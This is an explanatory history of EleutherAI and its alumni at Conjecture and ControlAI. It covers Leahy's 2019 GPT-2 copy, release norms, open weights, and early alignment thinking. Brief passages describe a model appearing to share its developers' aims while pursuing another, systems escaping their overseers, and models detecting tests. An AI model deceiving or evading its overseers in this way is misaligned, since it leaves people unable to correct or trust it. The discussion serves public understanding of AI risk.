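# How EleutherAI's Founders and Alumni Came to Disagree About AI Risk

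## EleutherAI, Conjecture and ControlAI: the people and the terms

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that trains, publishes and studies language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, a chat service, who wanted to copy GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had built but not published. Two of EleutherAI's three founders later started Conjecture, a London company that worked on making advanced AI safe and kept its research private by default. One of them, Connor Leahy, now works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban the development of AI far more capable than people. EleutherAI still publishes its models, and safety research is still a main part of its work. People who once ran the same project now hold opposite views on how to deal with the dangers of AI.

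### The three organisations

Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, whose name comes from the Greek word for liberty. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper that members wrote about how they work, most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from fields outside machine learning. They nonetheless produced the Pile, a large collection of text for training models, at the end of 2020, and then a series of models. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in early 2022 and was for a time the biggest open-source language model. In early 2023 the group became a non-profit institute. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, who build open data sets and training software, study how models learn, and do safety research. They still work mainly on the Discord server, which outsiders may join and watch.

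Conjecture grew out of this group. Leahy and Black founded it with Gabriel Alfour, and its founders and early staff were mostly EleutherAI alumni when it announced itself in April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). It was a for-profit company whose venture investors included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Conjecture's founders kept complete control. They planned to sell products to fund alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. They would use what they had learned at EleutherAI about training large models, but "without pushing the capabilities frontier", and would keep results private unless an internal review cleared them for release. Leahy was chief executive until 2026, and in March of that year he announced that the project was drawing to a close.

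ControlAI is a campaign organisation, not a laboratory. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it; Built In's *ControlAI*, a profile on a jobs site, gives 2023 as the founding year. Its staff draft bills, brief politicians, and make videos for the public. ControlAI's *About Us* lists it as a nonprofit in both Britain and the United States, and its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register lists donations as its main source of funding (Bundestag, 2026). ControlAI seeks an international prohibition on superintelligent AI, meaning a lasting legal ban rather than a fixed-length pause, and supports the continued development of narrower AI. Leahy advised the group before joining its staff and now leads its work with the US Congress. Adam Shimi, one of Conjecture's early researchers, also works at ControlAI, on policy.

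People moved between these organisations slowly and on good terms. Conjecture announced itself in April 2022, but Leahy and Black did not step down as leaders of EleutherAI until March 2023. For most of a year, they held leading positions in both EleutherAI, which published its work on principle, and Conjecture, whose policy was to withhold its work. When they stepped down, Leahy wrote that he was handing control to "my trusted friends". EleutherAI announced in the same post that Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit would run the new institute, with guidance from a board that would include Leahy and Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher at the University of North Carolina.

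It is unclear whether Leahy still sits on that board. EleutherAI's *Staff* page, as of 2 December 2026, does not list board members. ControlAI, his present employer, publishes a biography, *Connor Leahy*, that describes him as a founder of EleutherAI but mentions no current post there. Neither omission proves that he has left, but the 2023 announcement is too old to count as evidence that he remains, or to support a claim that EleutherAI still has a tie to the campaign for a ban.

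### The main people

| Person | Roles over time | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 and helped lead it until March 2023; co-founded Conjecture and was its chief executive until 2026 | US Executive Director of ControlAI; seat on EleutherAI's board unconfirmed |
| Sid Black | Co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 and Conjecture in 2022; left EleutherAI's leadership in March 2023 | Not on EleutherAI's staff list |
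| Leo Gao | Co-founded EleutherAI in 2020; lead author of the paper on the Pile | Not on EleutherAI's staff list |
| Stella Biderman | Early member of EleutherAI, not one of its three founders; took over its leadership with two others in 2023 | Executive director of EleutherAI |
| Gabriel Alfour | Co-founded Conjecture in 2022 | No current post confirmed; Leahy announced Conjecture's wind-down in March 2026 |
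| Andrea Miotti | Founded ControlAI | Chief executive of ControlAI |
| Curtis Huebner | Took over EleutherAI's leadership with Biderman and Purohit in 2023, as head of alignment | Not on EleutherAI's staff list |
| Nora Belrose | Leads EleutherAI's research on the inner workings of models | Head of interpretability at EleutherAI |

Leahy is the only person in the table known to have held posts at all three organisations. All three founders left EleutherAI, including Gao, who took no part in starting Conjecture. Of the three people who took over in 2023, only Biderman is still on the staff. EleutherAI's statements about open models in 2026 come largely from people who did not found it.

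### Language models and their weights

A language model is a program that predicts text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training means running the program over an enormous body of writing and adjusting the numbers inside it, again and again, so that the tokens which really came next receive higher probabilities. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the training text, the adjustments aim to make this sum as small as possible:

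−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The whole expression after "log" is the probability the model gave to the token at position t, given everything before it. A confident wrong guess adds a lot to the sum, while a confident right one adds almost nothing. To write, the model picks a token according to its predictions, adds it to the text, and repeats. Everything a chatbot does, including answering questions and writing software, comes from this loop, usually after further training on examples of good answers or on feedback about bad ones.

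A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The "20B" in GPT-NeoX-20B stands for about 20 billion of them. At two bytes per weight, the model is a file of roughly 40 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. Producing such a file takes specialised skill and a large cluster of expensive processors, but copying it costs next to nothing, and most arguments about open models depend in some way on that difference. Nobody can tell why a model answers as it does just by looking at its weights. Interpretability, Belrose's field, is the attempt to work that out.

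### Open release and access through an interface

A company that has trained a model can keep the file on its own machines and let customers send text and receive text back through an application programming interface (API), as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The company can then refuse certain requests, record what people ask, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. Customers can read the model's output but cannot inspect the model itself, and they have to trust the company that it hasn't changed.

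The alternative is to publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, study its internal workings, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can teach a model medical vocabulary, but it can also remove its trained tendency to refuse some requests. Publication is final in practice, because a developer who later finds a fault can release a better version but cannot delete the copies other people hold.

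An AI model is "open source" in the strict sense if its developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can check how the model was made and build it again. People often use the term more loosely. EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023, are more open than most. The institute published their training data, the order in which the models were trained on it, and copies of the weights saved at many points during training. Researchers can use these to find out when during training a model gained an ability, which they couldn't learn from an API or the final weights alone.

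### Alignment, misuse and loss of control

Conjecture set out to work on alignment, which is hard because training adjusts a model according to its outputs. A developer who wants the model to have a certain aim can only reward behaviour that looks like that aim. A model that has learned a different aim may behave identically as long as the two aims agree, or as long as it does better by appearing to share the intended one. Conjecture's first research agenda included deception of this second kind. The company concentrated on prosaic alignment, the attempt to align systems built by roughly the methods developers already use, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

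People who speak of catastrophic risk from AI mean mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and they have in mind two ways it could happen. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid, and the system does what it is told. Better alignment with the user's wishes would make this worse. In loss of control, the system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Keeping a model behind an API offers some protection against misuse, since the company can refuse the request. It offers much less protection against loss of control, because the system that escapes its overseers might be running in the company's own data centre. An argument about open weights can therefore be sound for one of these dangers and irrelevant to the other.

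A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but would be a weak model now. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* instead defines it by power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A system that outdid every expert but ran on an isolated machine would be superintelligent in the usual sense and arguably not in ControlAI's. The choice of definition matters for a campaign that wants a law, because regulators can at least test a model's abilities while it is still in the laboratory, but they might learn that it was more powerful than a nation only once it was too late to enforce anything.

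### One group, two conclusions

Both people who left EleutherAI and people who stayed were worried about AI. When Leahy and Black handed over in 2023, the new leadership included a head of alignment, Huebner, as The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported at the time. The institute also announced that it would take on more alignment and interpretability projects. Its mission statement today calls the technology "both highly promising and potentially dangerous", though "potentially dangerous" could cover spam as easily as extinction. The staff's research is better evidence of concern, because people who thought the danger imaginary would have little reason to choose such subjects. They are developing safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning by whoever downloads a model, and they study deception in models and whether a model can detect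 that someone is testing it.

Leahy did not repudiate EleutherAI when he left. In his farewell he wrote that the alignment problem was "still far from being solved" and credited EleutherAI with the skills and friendships that let him take his next steps. ControlAI's biography of him still presents the founding of EleutherAI as the achievement that first made him prominent.

The two camps began from similar expectations about the technology. Conjecture's founders accepted the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models keep getting more capable as developers give them more data and computing power, and they thought the first AGI would probably come from current machine learning methods. Someone who believes this has reason to give independent researchers large models early, while the models are still weak enough to study safely, but also has reason to fear that every published model or training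 technique brings dangerous systems nearer.

Neither camp wants to leave decisions about AI to the frontier companies. EleutherAI says these decisions should not belong only to the employees of a few companies that develop AI for profit, and it wants many more people to be able to examine the models and build their own. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called on governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He wants a law that bans anyone from building a superintelligent system, whether in the open or behind an API.

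## 2019: Connor Leahy copies GPT-2 and decides not to release it

In June 2019, a year before he helped found EleutherAI, Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. That month he publicly argued for releasing his copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had held back as too risky, but a week later he argued against releasing it. His reasons for changing his mind had little to do with GPT-2 itself.

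### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and fake social media posts. OpenAI published a much smaller version, but not the training data or training code. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish.

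In May OpenAI settled on what it called a staged release. It put out a version with about 350 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, while selected partners studied the larger versions early. OpenAI wanted to give people time to look for harms at each size before it released the next.

A delay like this works only if everyone else who can build the model also waits. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and puts the computing cost of a copy at $25,000 to $50,000. Most hobbyists could not afford that, but a student could make a copy if someone else paid for the computing.

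### Leahy's copy and his case for release

Leahy worked on his copy for about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which he posted on 6 June, he wrote that he had spent €600 to €800 of his own money and had never before used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2. Google gave him free computing power through a programme that lent its specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to researchers. When Leahy mentioned that he needed more, the staff usually provided it. He told Shevlane that he had almost given up when they offered him a machine big enough for the full model, and he valued the computing at about $43,000. Aaron Gokaslan, a student who received the same help, said that Google wanted to show how easily its chips could train large models.

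On the same day, Leahy published a much longer essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. He announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to, and he gave readers an email address for their objections.

He thought a public GPT-2 might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He didn't want to leave that job to detection software, because people would then be trusting a machine instead of their own judgement. He also believed secrecy was protecting very little, since he thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did if they had the computing power. And he assumed OpenAI was acting out of greed, as "a big entity that's hoarding information". He told Shevlane he had a less public-spirited motive as well, which was that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth and copying something off limits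 was "much cooler" than copying something ordinary.

### The argument that changed his mind

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and two of GPT-2's authors, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Clark told him more about how people might misuse the model, citing Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. The call improved Leahy's opinion of OpenAI and made him somewhat more worried about misuse, but he still planned to release his model.

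He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which does theoretical work on how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded most of Leahy's argument. He told Shevlane that he had begun by saying the direct effects of release would not be very bad, because a machine for producing babble is a small danger next to the far more powerful systems of the future. He was more concerned with how AI laboratories would behave when they built those systems. He thought laboratories would need time to make the systems safe, and would be more likely to take it if the field already accepted that a developer with doubts may wait. OpenAI had made an early, imperfect attempt at such caution. If a student overrode it and was widely praised, the next laboratory with doubts would expect ridicule for waiting.

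Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to be the famous first case of someone breaking the norm, and he described the field's existing rule as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". On 13 June he announced his decision in a second essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He wrote that someone would some day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed shared safety norms before then. Without them, he argued, competition to publish and sell first would become a "race to the bottom".

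Leahy still disagreed with OpenAI's view of GPT-2. Some of his earlier arguments now seemed weaker to him, but he wrote, "Overall I still stand by most of what I said." He had accepted a reason for withholding the model that would apply even if the model were harmless.

That makes the argument powerful but hard to limit. On its own, it would support a delay whenever a developer voiced a sincere worry, however weak the evidence, and delay has drawbacks. Rowan Zellers led a university team that built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that specialised in fake news. He told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers cannot build defences against a model they cannot study. His team at first sent its largest model only to researchers who asked for it. Shlegeris's argument is compatible with that kind of limited access, but does not settle how long the public should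 wait or who should count as a researcher.

### How good the copy was

Leahy had announced a copy of GPT-2 before he had properly tested it. The standard test is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. It starts from the sum that training tries to make small, divides it by the number of tokens N, and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

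A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Leahy published the comparison, with help from OpenAI, on 13 June in his *Addendum*. The last column of the table gives what OpenAI listed as the best results before GPT-2.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Best before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
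| LAMBADA (last words of story passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

Leahy's copy matched GPT-2's size and most of its design but performed much worse. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 typically gave the right answer a probability of about 12 per cent, while the copy gave it less than 1 per cent. On all three tests the copy also fell short of the records GPT-2 had beaten, although some of those records were set by models trained on the same kind of text as the test, an advantage Leahy's model did not have.

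Leahy admitted in the *Addendum* that he had let training and test data mix, used measures whose mathematics he did not understand, and taken his sample texts from a half-trained version. He wrote that he had "got cold feet" and acted rashly. He doubted that the model was even as dangerous as the small one OpenAI had published in February. He still withheld it, because someone might save computing power by building a better model from it, and because releasing it would undercut what he was now saying about norms.

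The result weakens one of his arguments for release, that GPT-2 was easy to copy, because his own attempt showed that code and hardware were not enough. It also supports readers who called his restraint purely symbolic, a point Leahy accepted in a comment under the essay. Some suggested that a student embarrassed by a poor model had found a flattering reason to keep it private, and critics later accused him of overstating his work in other ways. The order of events counts somewhat against the embarrassment explanation. Leahy still planned to release the model after an hour with friendly, well-known people at OpenAI, and changed his mind because of an argument that did not depend on the model's quality. But he published the poor scores and the decision on the same day, so nobody can be sure what he would have done with a model as good as GPT-2.

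Leahy also withheld less than his essay might suggest. He kept the training code online, along with instructions for collecting the data and a smaller model he called PrettyBig. When he posted PrettyBig, it was slightly larger than any version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released.

### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy's choice in June is a small case of the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). It arises when several people can each take some step alone, all want what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest but fallible estimate of whether the step would do good. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic person decides for the group, because the step happens as soon as one person thinks it worthwhile. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one has made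 a large mistake.

If each person has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, which makes p about 16 per cent. The chance that someone goes ahead is then about half with four people and 97 per cent with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and their estimates are correct on average.

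"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that each person become less willing to act alone. People can compare their reasons first, or ask themselves what it would mean if they were the most optimistic person in the group. Leahy compared reasons. He announced a release date, asked for objections and read every reply. He decided against release even though he thought perhaps a majority of those who wrote to him favoured it. Most of them could not have trained the model, however, and the curse depends on the people who could. Several of those people were holding back. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, had said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did.

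Leahy might have done better to write to OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline, as some readers told him. But Shlegeris has said he would not have contacted Leahy if the plan had stayed private.

The curse also applies only if the step is harmful, which is doubtful for GPT-2 alone. Shlegeris himself expected little direct damage. The idea applies better to his concern about norms. If researchers are trying to establish a habit of waiting, a single well-publicised release can damage it, and anyone able to train the model can make that release.

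### The students who did release a copy

On 22 August, ten weeks after Leahy's decision, two master's students at Brown University released a copy of the full GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, they argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, many other people could too, and withholding it would not stop them. Second, they argued that publishing such a model would help defenders, because these models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

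This copy worked, with perplexities generally a little worse than those of the largest version of GPT-2 and better than those of the second largest. The students had started from the published code for Grover and changed few of its settings, while Leahy had written much of his own training code and guessed at details that OpenAI had not disclosed. The students estimated that one training run cost about $50,000, and Google again provided the computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had used $500,000 worth of computing in all, most of it wasted, and that a patient person could do it for less than $10,000. So Leahy's claim about how easy it was to copy GPT-2 was roughly right, although his own model had not shown it.

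Google had asked the students to release their model quietly because it did not want a repeat of the attention Leahy had drawn. They had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no answer, and they never spoke to OpenAI's policy team. Nobody gave them the hour of conversation that Leahy got. Such a conversation might not have changed their minds, because Gokaslan believes more broadly in public access. In *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook, 2025), a profile in Brown's alumni magazine, he said he wanted anyone to be able to make a small model of this kind or adapt an existing one.

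Some evidence supports their claim about defence, though it concerns their data more than their model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the text collection they published with the model helped to train RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook. OpenAI then used RoBERTa to build a detector for GPT-2's output. The detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

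### After OpenAI's full release

In September the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, and one of its staff admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. It had delayed a malicious user by about four to seven months, and several companies, including Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, had kept the weights of large models private.

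In February OpenAI had feared that people would misuse GPT-2, but by then it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers working with it had shown, however, that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that the model was safe, since OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. By 2024, cost was hardly a barrier to training a model of that class. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost at around $20.

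Once OpenAI had published its model, Leahy published his too. This was consistent with what he had written in June, because he was no longer overriding another developer's caution. In his release notes, preserved in a copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms, he called his version "(inferior)". In June he had thought he knew what was wrong with it and could easily fix it, but he wrote in the notes that he never found the cause.

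Leahy's essay arguing for release was the first in a series. He published the second part, *Power and Security in the 21st Century*, in July and the third, subtitled *The looming future we would rather ignore*, on 30 December.

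## 2020 to 2021: open-source hackers and alignment on the Discord server

Six months after the last of those essays, Leahy suggested copying GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The group that formed to do this meant to publish what it built, unlike Leahy in 2019, although several of its leading members thought AI might lead to catastrophe.

### How the group formed

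In early July 2020 Leahy was spending time on a Discord server run by Shawn Presser, who later helped assemble the Pile. He saw a paper that made training very large models look almost possible. "Wouldn't it be fun to do this?" he asked, as he recalled in 2022 on an Open Source Initiative podcast. A member called bmk replied, "this but unironically". The people who took up the idea soon crowded Presser's channels, and on 7 July they opened their own server, LibreAI. Within weeks, after a poll that drew many suggestions but few votes, they renamed it EleutherAI.

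In the retrospective that EleutherAI (2021) published on the server's first anniversary, members admitted they "didn't actually expect to get very far". Leahy still had free use of Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project, so they began writing code to train models on them. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed Leahy in early 2021, the team calculated that training a model like GPT-3 would take more than two years even with this generous supply.

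CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, then offered EleutherAI its graphics processors (GPUs). Biderman announced the terms on the server at the start of January 2021. EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use. Neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave wanted a model it could offer its own customers. OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, and Biderman added that CoreWeave was keen on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

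She also pointed out that the group had planned to publish anyway. But the deal made it harder to back out. If members had decided halfway through that the model was too dangerous, they would have had to break a promise to the company that supplied their hardware.

The main releases were:

- **1 January 2021:** the Pile
- **21 March 2021:** GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters
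- **June 2021:** GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters
- **9 February 2022:** GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI never reached its original target of a model like GPT-3. The founders had told VentureBeat they hoped to deliver one as early as August 2021, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware, and their largest model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Each of their models was still the largest English model of its type that anyone could download when it came out, not counting an 11-billion-parameter model that performed badly.

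The GPT-Neo models sat in storage for several months before anyone released them. Members thought of the models as practice for something much bigger and, in their own words, "promptly forgot about them", so the delay had nothing to do with caution. They were surprised when people downloaded the models more than 100,000 times. GPT-J began as a way to use spare TPUs while the group waited for CoreWeave's machines, and it performed about as well as the GPT-3 model closest to it in size.

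### Hacker play and talk of doom

Much of the anniversary retrospective consists of jokes. In April 2021 the group announced that it was rebranding as GooseAI and would prioritize a "Goose-Oriented Object Search Engine". CoreWeave and a partner later used the GooseAI name for a real service for running language models. Many members went by pseudonyms. One channel had a bot, BATbot McHorse, that used EleutherAI's idle GPUs to draw pictures on request. It had made more than 35,000 pictures by the first anniversary.

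The hackers were also relaxed about copyright. The Pile included more than 100 gigabytes of books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and its makers acknowledged that the copyright owners had not authorised anyone to post the books online. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that "a pirate data hosting service" stored the finished data set, thanks to an anonymous man known as The Archivist.

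They also resented being shut out. Shivanshu Purohit, a later leader of the group, wrote that he arrived as "one of the salty people" without access to GPT-3. The retrospective calls OpenAI "stingy with details" about its training data and includes a joke about a child who asks for OpenAI and is told there is OpenAI at home.

People also talked about the end of the world in the same channels. A member called Zermelane found the server "unexpectedly terrifying", because people would discuss a good test result and then banter just as cheerfully about "how the Earth is going to be taken apart by AGI". bmk compared AI development to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere but concluded that it almost certainly would not. In bmk's version, "atmospheric ignition is the default rather than the unlikely outcome", the workers are nobodies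 from the internet, and there are five Soviet Unions.

These two cultures got along partly because both objected to closed models. The hackers were annoyed that they couldn't play with them, and the people interested in alignment were worried that they couldn't look inside them. The retrospective takes up the alignment concern, arguing that companies that sell AI have reasons to "downplay risks and discourage security probing". Publishing a large model would satisfy both groups, so in 2020 and 2021 nobody had to decide which purpose came first.

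### Alignment in the paper on the Pile

The retrospective also calls alignment one of the most important problems of our lifetime, if not the most important, and says that safety research "was always a primary motivation". That is hard to reconcile with the story of the joke. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that the project began as a hobby for "bored hackers", and that they thought harder about whether it was a good idea once it had gone further than they expected.

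Six months before the anniversary, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) had already discussed this concern at some length in *The Pile*. *The Pile* mostly describes how they combined 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code and chat logs, into about 886 gigabytes of English text. Near the end, they discuss the worry that AI may soon outdo people at all economically relevant tasks before anyone knows how to align it. They "accept the reality that the Pile could potentially accelerate AI timelines", meaning that it might bring such systems sooner.

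They gave three replies. First, competition and curiosity make it "incredibly difficult, if not impossible" to halt a technology. Second, researchers can solve alignment only by building and testing systems and learning from failures, which the team hoped would be "non-existential". Third, powerful models will need to be able to read morally objectionable material without imitating it, so documenting such material is better than removing all of it. The second reply is the most substantial, though it supports experimenting with large models more directly than it supports giving everyone the means to train them. The third is about how models should behave and does not address the fear of going too fast.

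Leahy wrote the paper with eleven others, and he now campaigns for the kind of halt they called nearly impossible. He was just as fatalistic that winter, when he told VentureBeat that whoever had the biggest computer would build the biggest and best model. He wished it were otherwise, he said, but "there isn't really anything that can be done about it." Someone who believes this has little to lose by publishing a model somewhat smaller than those large companies already have.

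### Leo Gao on what larger models would mean

By June 2021 the server's discussions had led to a fuller argument. In *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021), Gao asked what would happen if models kept getting better at predicting text. He posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, and warned that it was mostly intuition and did not represent the views of all EleutherAI members.

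He started from the idea that people write in response to things in the world. To predict their writing perfectly, a program would have to model whatever caused it, including the writers and much of what they observed. A perfect text predictor could therefore transform society, even though predicting text sounds like a modest task.

Real models learn whatever is easiest. A model that reads only encyclopaedia articles may do best by learning which words go together. If it also reads tweets, novels and scientific papers, learning something about the people who wrote them all becomes relatively easier. Gao compared this to a coin toss. A program that has to reproduce only a list of heads and tails can pick at random, but one that has to reproduce high-definition video of the coin may do better to simulate its motion. He described text as having high "resolution" if few possible states of the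 world could have produced it.

This mattered for safety because two models could write equally well while working differently inside. One might have learned concepts that roughly match human ones, and the other only patterns among words. The second would be just as capable on familiar text, but researchers would have nothing they could use to steer it, and it might fail once the world changed. Gao thought this was the worst combination and suggested that developers could make it less likely by choosing richer data.

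He then turned to scaling laws. Researchers had found that a model's average prediction error, or loss, falls in a regular way as developers spend more computing power on training. The relationship looks roughly like this:

L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If the formula held however much computing power was used, the loss would approach zero. But nobody could predict every word that people write, so the curve has to level off at some point. Gao described two ways this could happen.

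In Gao's weak scenario, progress stalls early. Training rewards a model more for grammar than for truth, and the model might use up its capacity on the names of small towns and common typing errors before it learned to reason. Language models would then never become dangerous. In the strong scenario, the model eventually runs out of such easy patterns to learn, and its reasoning then improves quickly, with almost no warning in the loss curve. Gao leaned towards the strong scenario because people who bet that neural networks could not do something had usually lost. "If this scenario happens, we're probably screwed if we don't plan for it," he wrote, and he thought planning might not be enough.

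Language models progressed beyond good grammar, but they are not a clean test of his argument because developers now train them to solve problems as well as to predict text.

If Gao was right, the first AI to transform the world might well be a language model, perhaps only a few orders of magnitude larger than those of 2021. Safety researchers could then work on the models they had instead of preparing for an unknown future design. Gao's most ambitious proposal was to find a model's understanding of human values and use it as the goal of another system, which he gave about a 10 per cent chance of working. He also suggested having models imitate careful people, help people judge difficult questions, or answer only questions about science. None of these had to be a complete solution, because he hoped that a roughly aligned system could help researchers work out how to align a stronger one.

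One reader, Charlie Steiner, pointed to a weakness in the first idea. A system that searches hard for whatever a model rates most highly may find something grotesque that happens to score well, as image programs had done when used to generate the most dog-like picture possible. Gao had conceded in the post that the extracted values might not hold up under that kind of search.

Several of Gao's proposals required researchers to open up a model or retrain it, which GPT-3's API did not allow. This made EleutherAI's hobby useful to safety research. Gao considered whether the post might be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. He decided that "that ship sailed" when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and that companies were already racing to build larger models. He thanked Leahy and Adam Shimi, among others, for their comments. Both later worked under Conjecture's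 policy of secrecy.

### Research in public

EleutherAI published its finished models and also let anyone watch its members make them. In October 2022 the paper *EleutherAI* described this as "science in the open". Anyone who joined the server could read every conversation except those in a few channels for administrators and moderators. There was no formal membership, so anyone who considered themselves a member was one.

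Projects started when someone had an idea and tried it out. If it looked promising, that person recruited volunteers from the server, asked for shared computing power and perhaps got a channel for the project. Strangers reading along offered help. Members shared failed experiments and half-formed guesses more readily than academics usually do. The paper reports that some newcomers with no research experience were leading projects within weeks.

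This also made it hard to keep anything back. In a short passage headed "Not Everything Should Be Public", the paper acknowledges that some research could do more harm than good and might even contribute to existential risks. It says that members thought carefully about major releases but could not examine every conversation in the same way, and relied on community norms. By the time anyone recognised a dangerous idea, it would already be in a searchable chat history. EleutherAI had no employment contracts to bind its volunteers to secrecy, and a secret project could not easily recruit volunteers because people found projects by seeing them discussed.

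Outsiders closely watched the training of GPT-NeoX-20B. Members left the online record of the run public but did not announce it, because they were curious who would notice. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, an anonymous 4chan user found it first, and by late November 2021 others there had found it too and people were asking about the model. The group lost nothing by this game, but a group that wanted to hide a training method could not leave such records public.

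A group can publish models without working this openly. According to the paper, BigScience, another collaboration that released a large model, worked in an invitation-only chat group, and LAION, which built open data sets, did much of its research on a private server. EleutherAI could also have debated sensitive ideas in private, but members believed that working in public was a large part of why the group had succeeded.

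### How many members cared about alignment

EleutherAI said in a 2022 paper that it had focused on alignment and other AI risks "since its inception", and that these concerns were more pervasive there than at similar organisations. The Discord server had a section for technical discussion of alignment and hosted reading groups for beginners. In early 2021 VentureBeat described EleutherAI as a grassroots effort to open-source machine learning research, but a year later The Decoder, in *GPT-3 alternative*, listed alignment first among the group's interests. The Decoder may simply have repeated the group's own description.

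Individual members' accounts were more mixed. Of the ten who wrote personal reflections for the first anniversary, only two mentioned safety or alignment. Purohit wrote that he had "started focusing on AI safety for the first time in my life" because of the server. Gao listed alignment and memes among the things people liked to discuss. Horace He, who worked on machine learning software, thought that those who stayed had "nothing in common but an interest in pushing AI research forward". Others wrote about friendship, learning, or getting through the pandemic. Many people had come to make art, and one group was trying to copy AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

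Nobody had asked members whether they were worried, so the figure of two out of ten doesn't measure how many were. Leahy did not mention danger in his own contribution. He wrote that EleutherAI had given him hope, and called it a "crack in the pervasive narrative of disempowerment". Still, the remark by He is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment was at the core of everyone's motivation. Purohit's account suggests that a smaller number of people cared a great deal about alignment and persuaded some of those who had come for the models.

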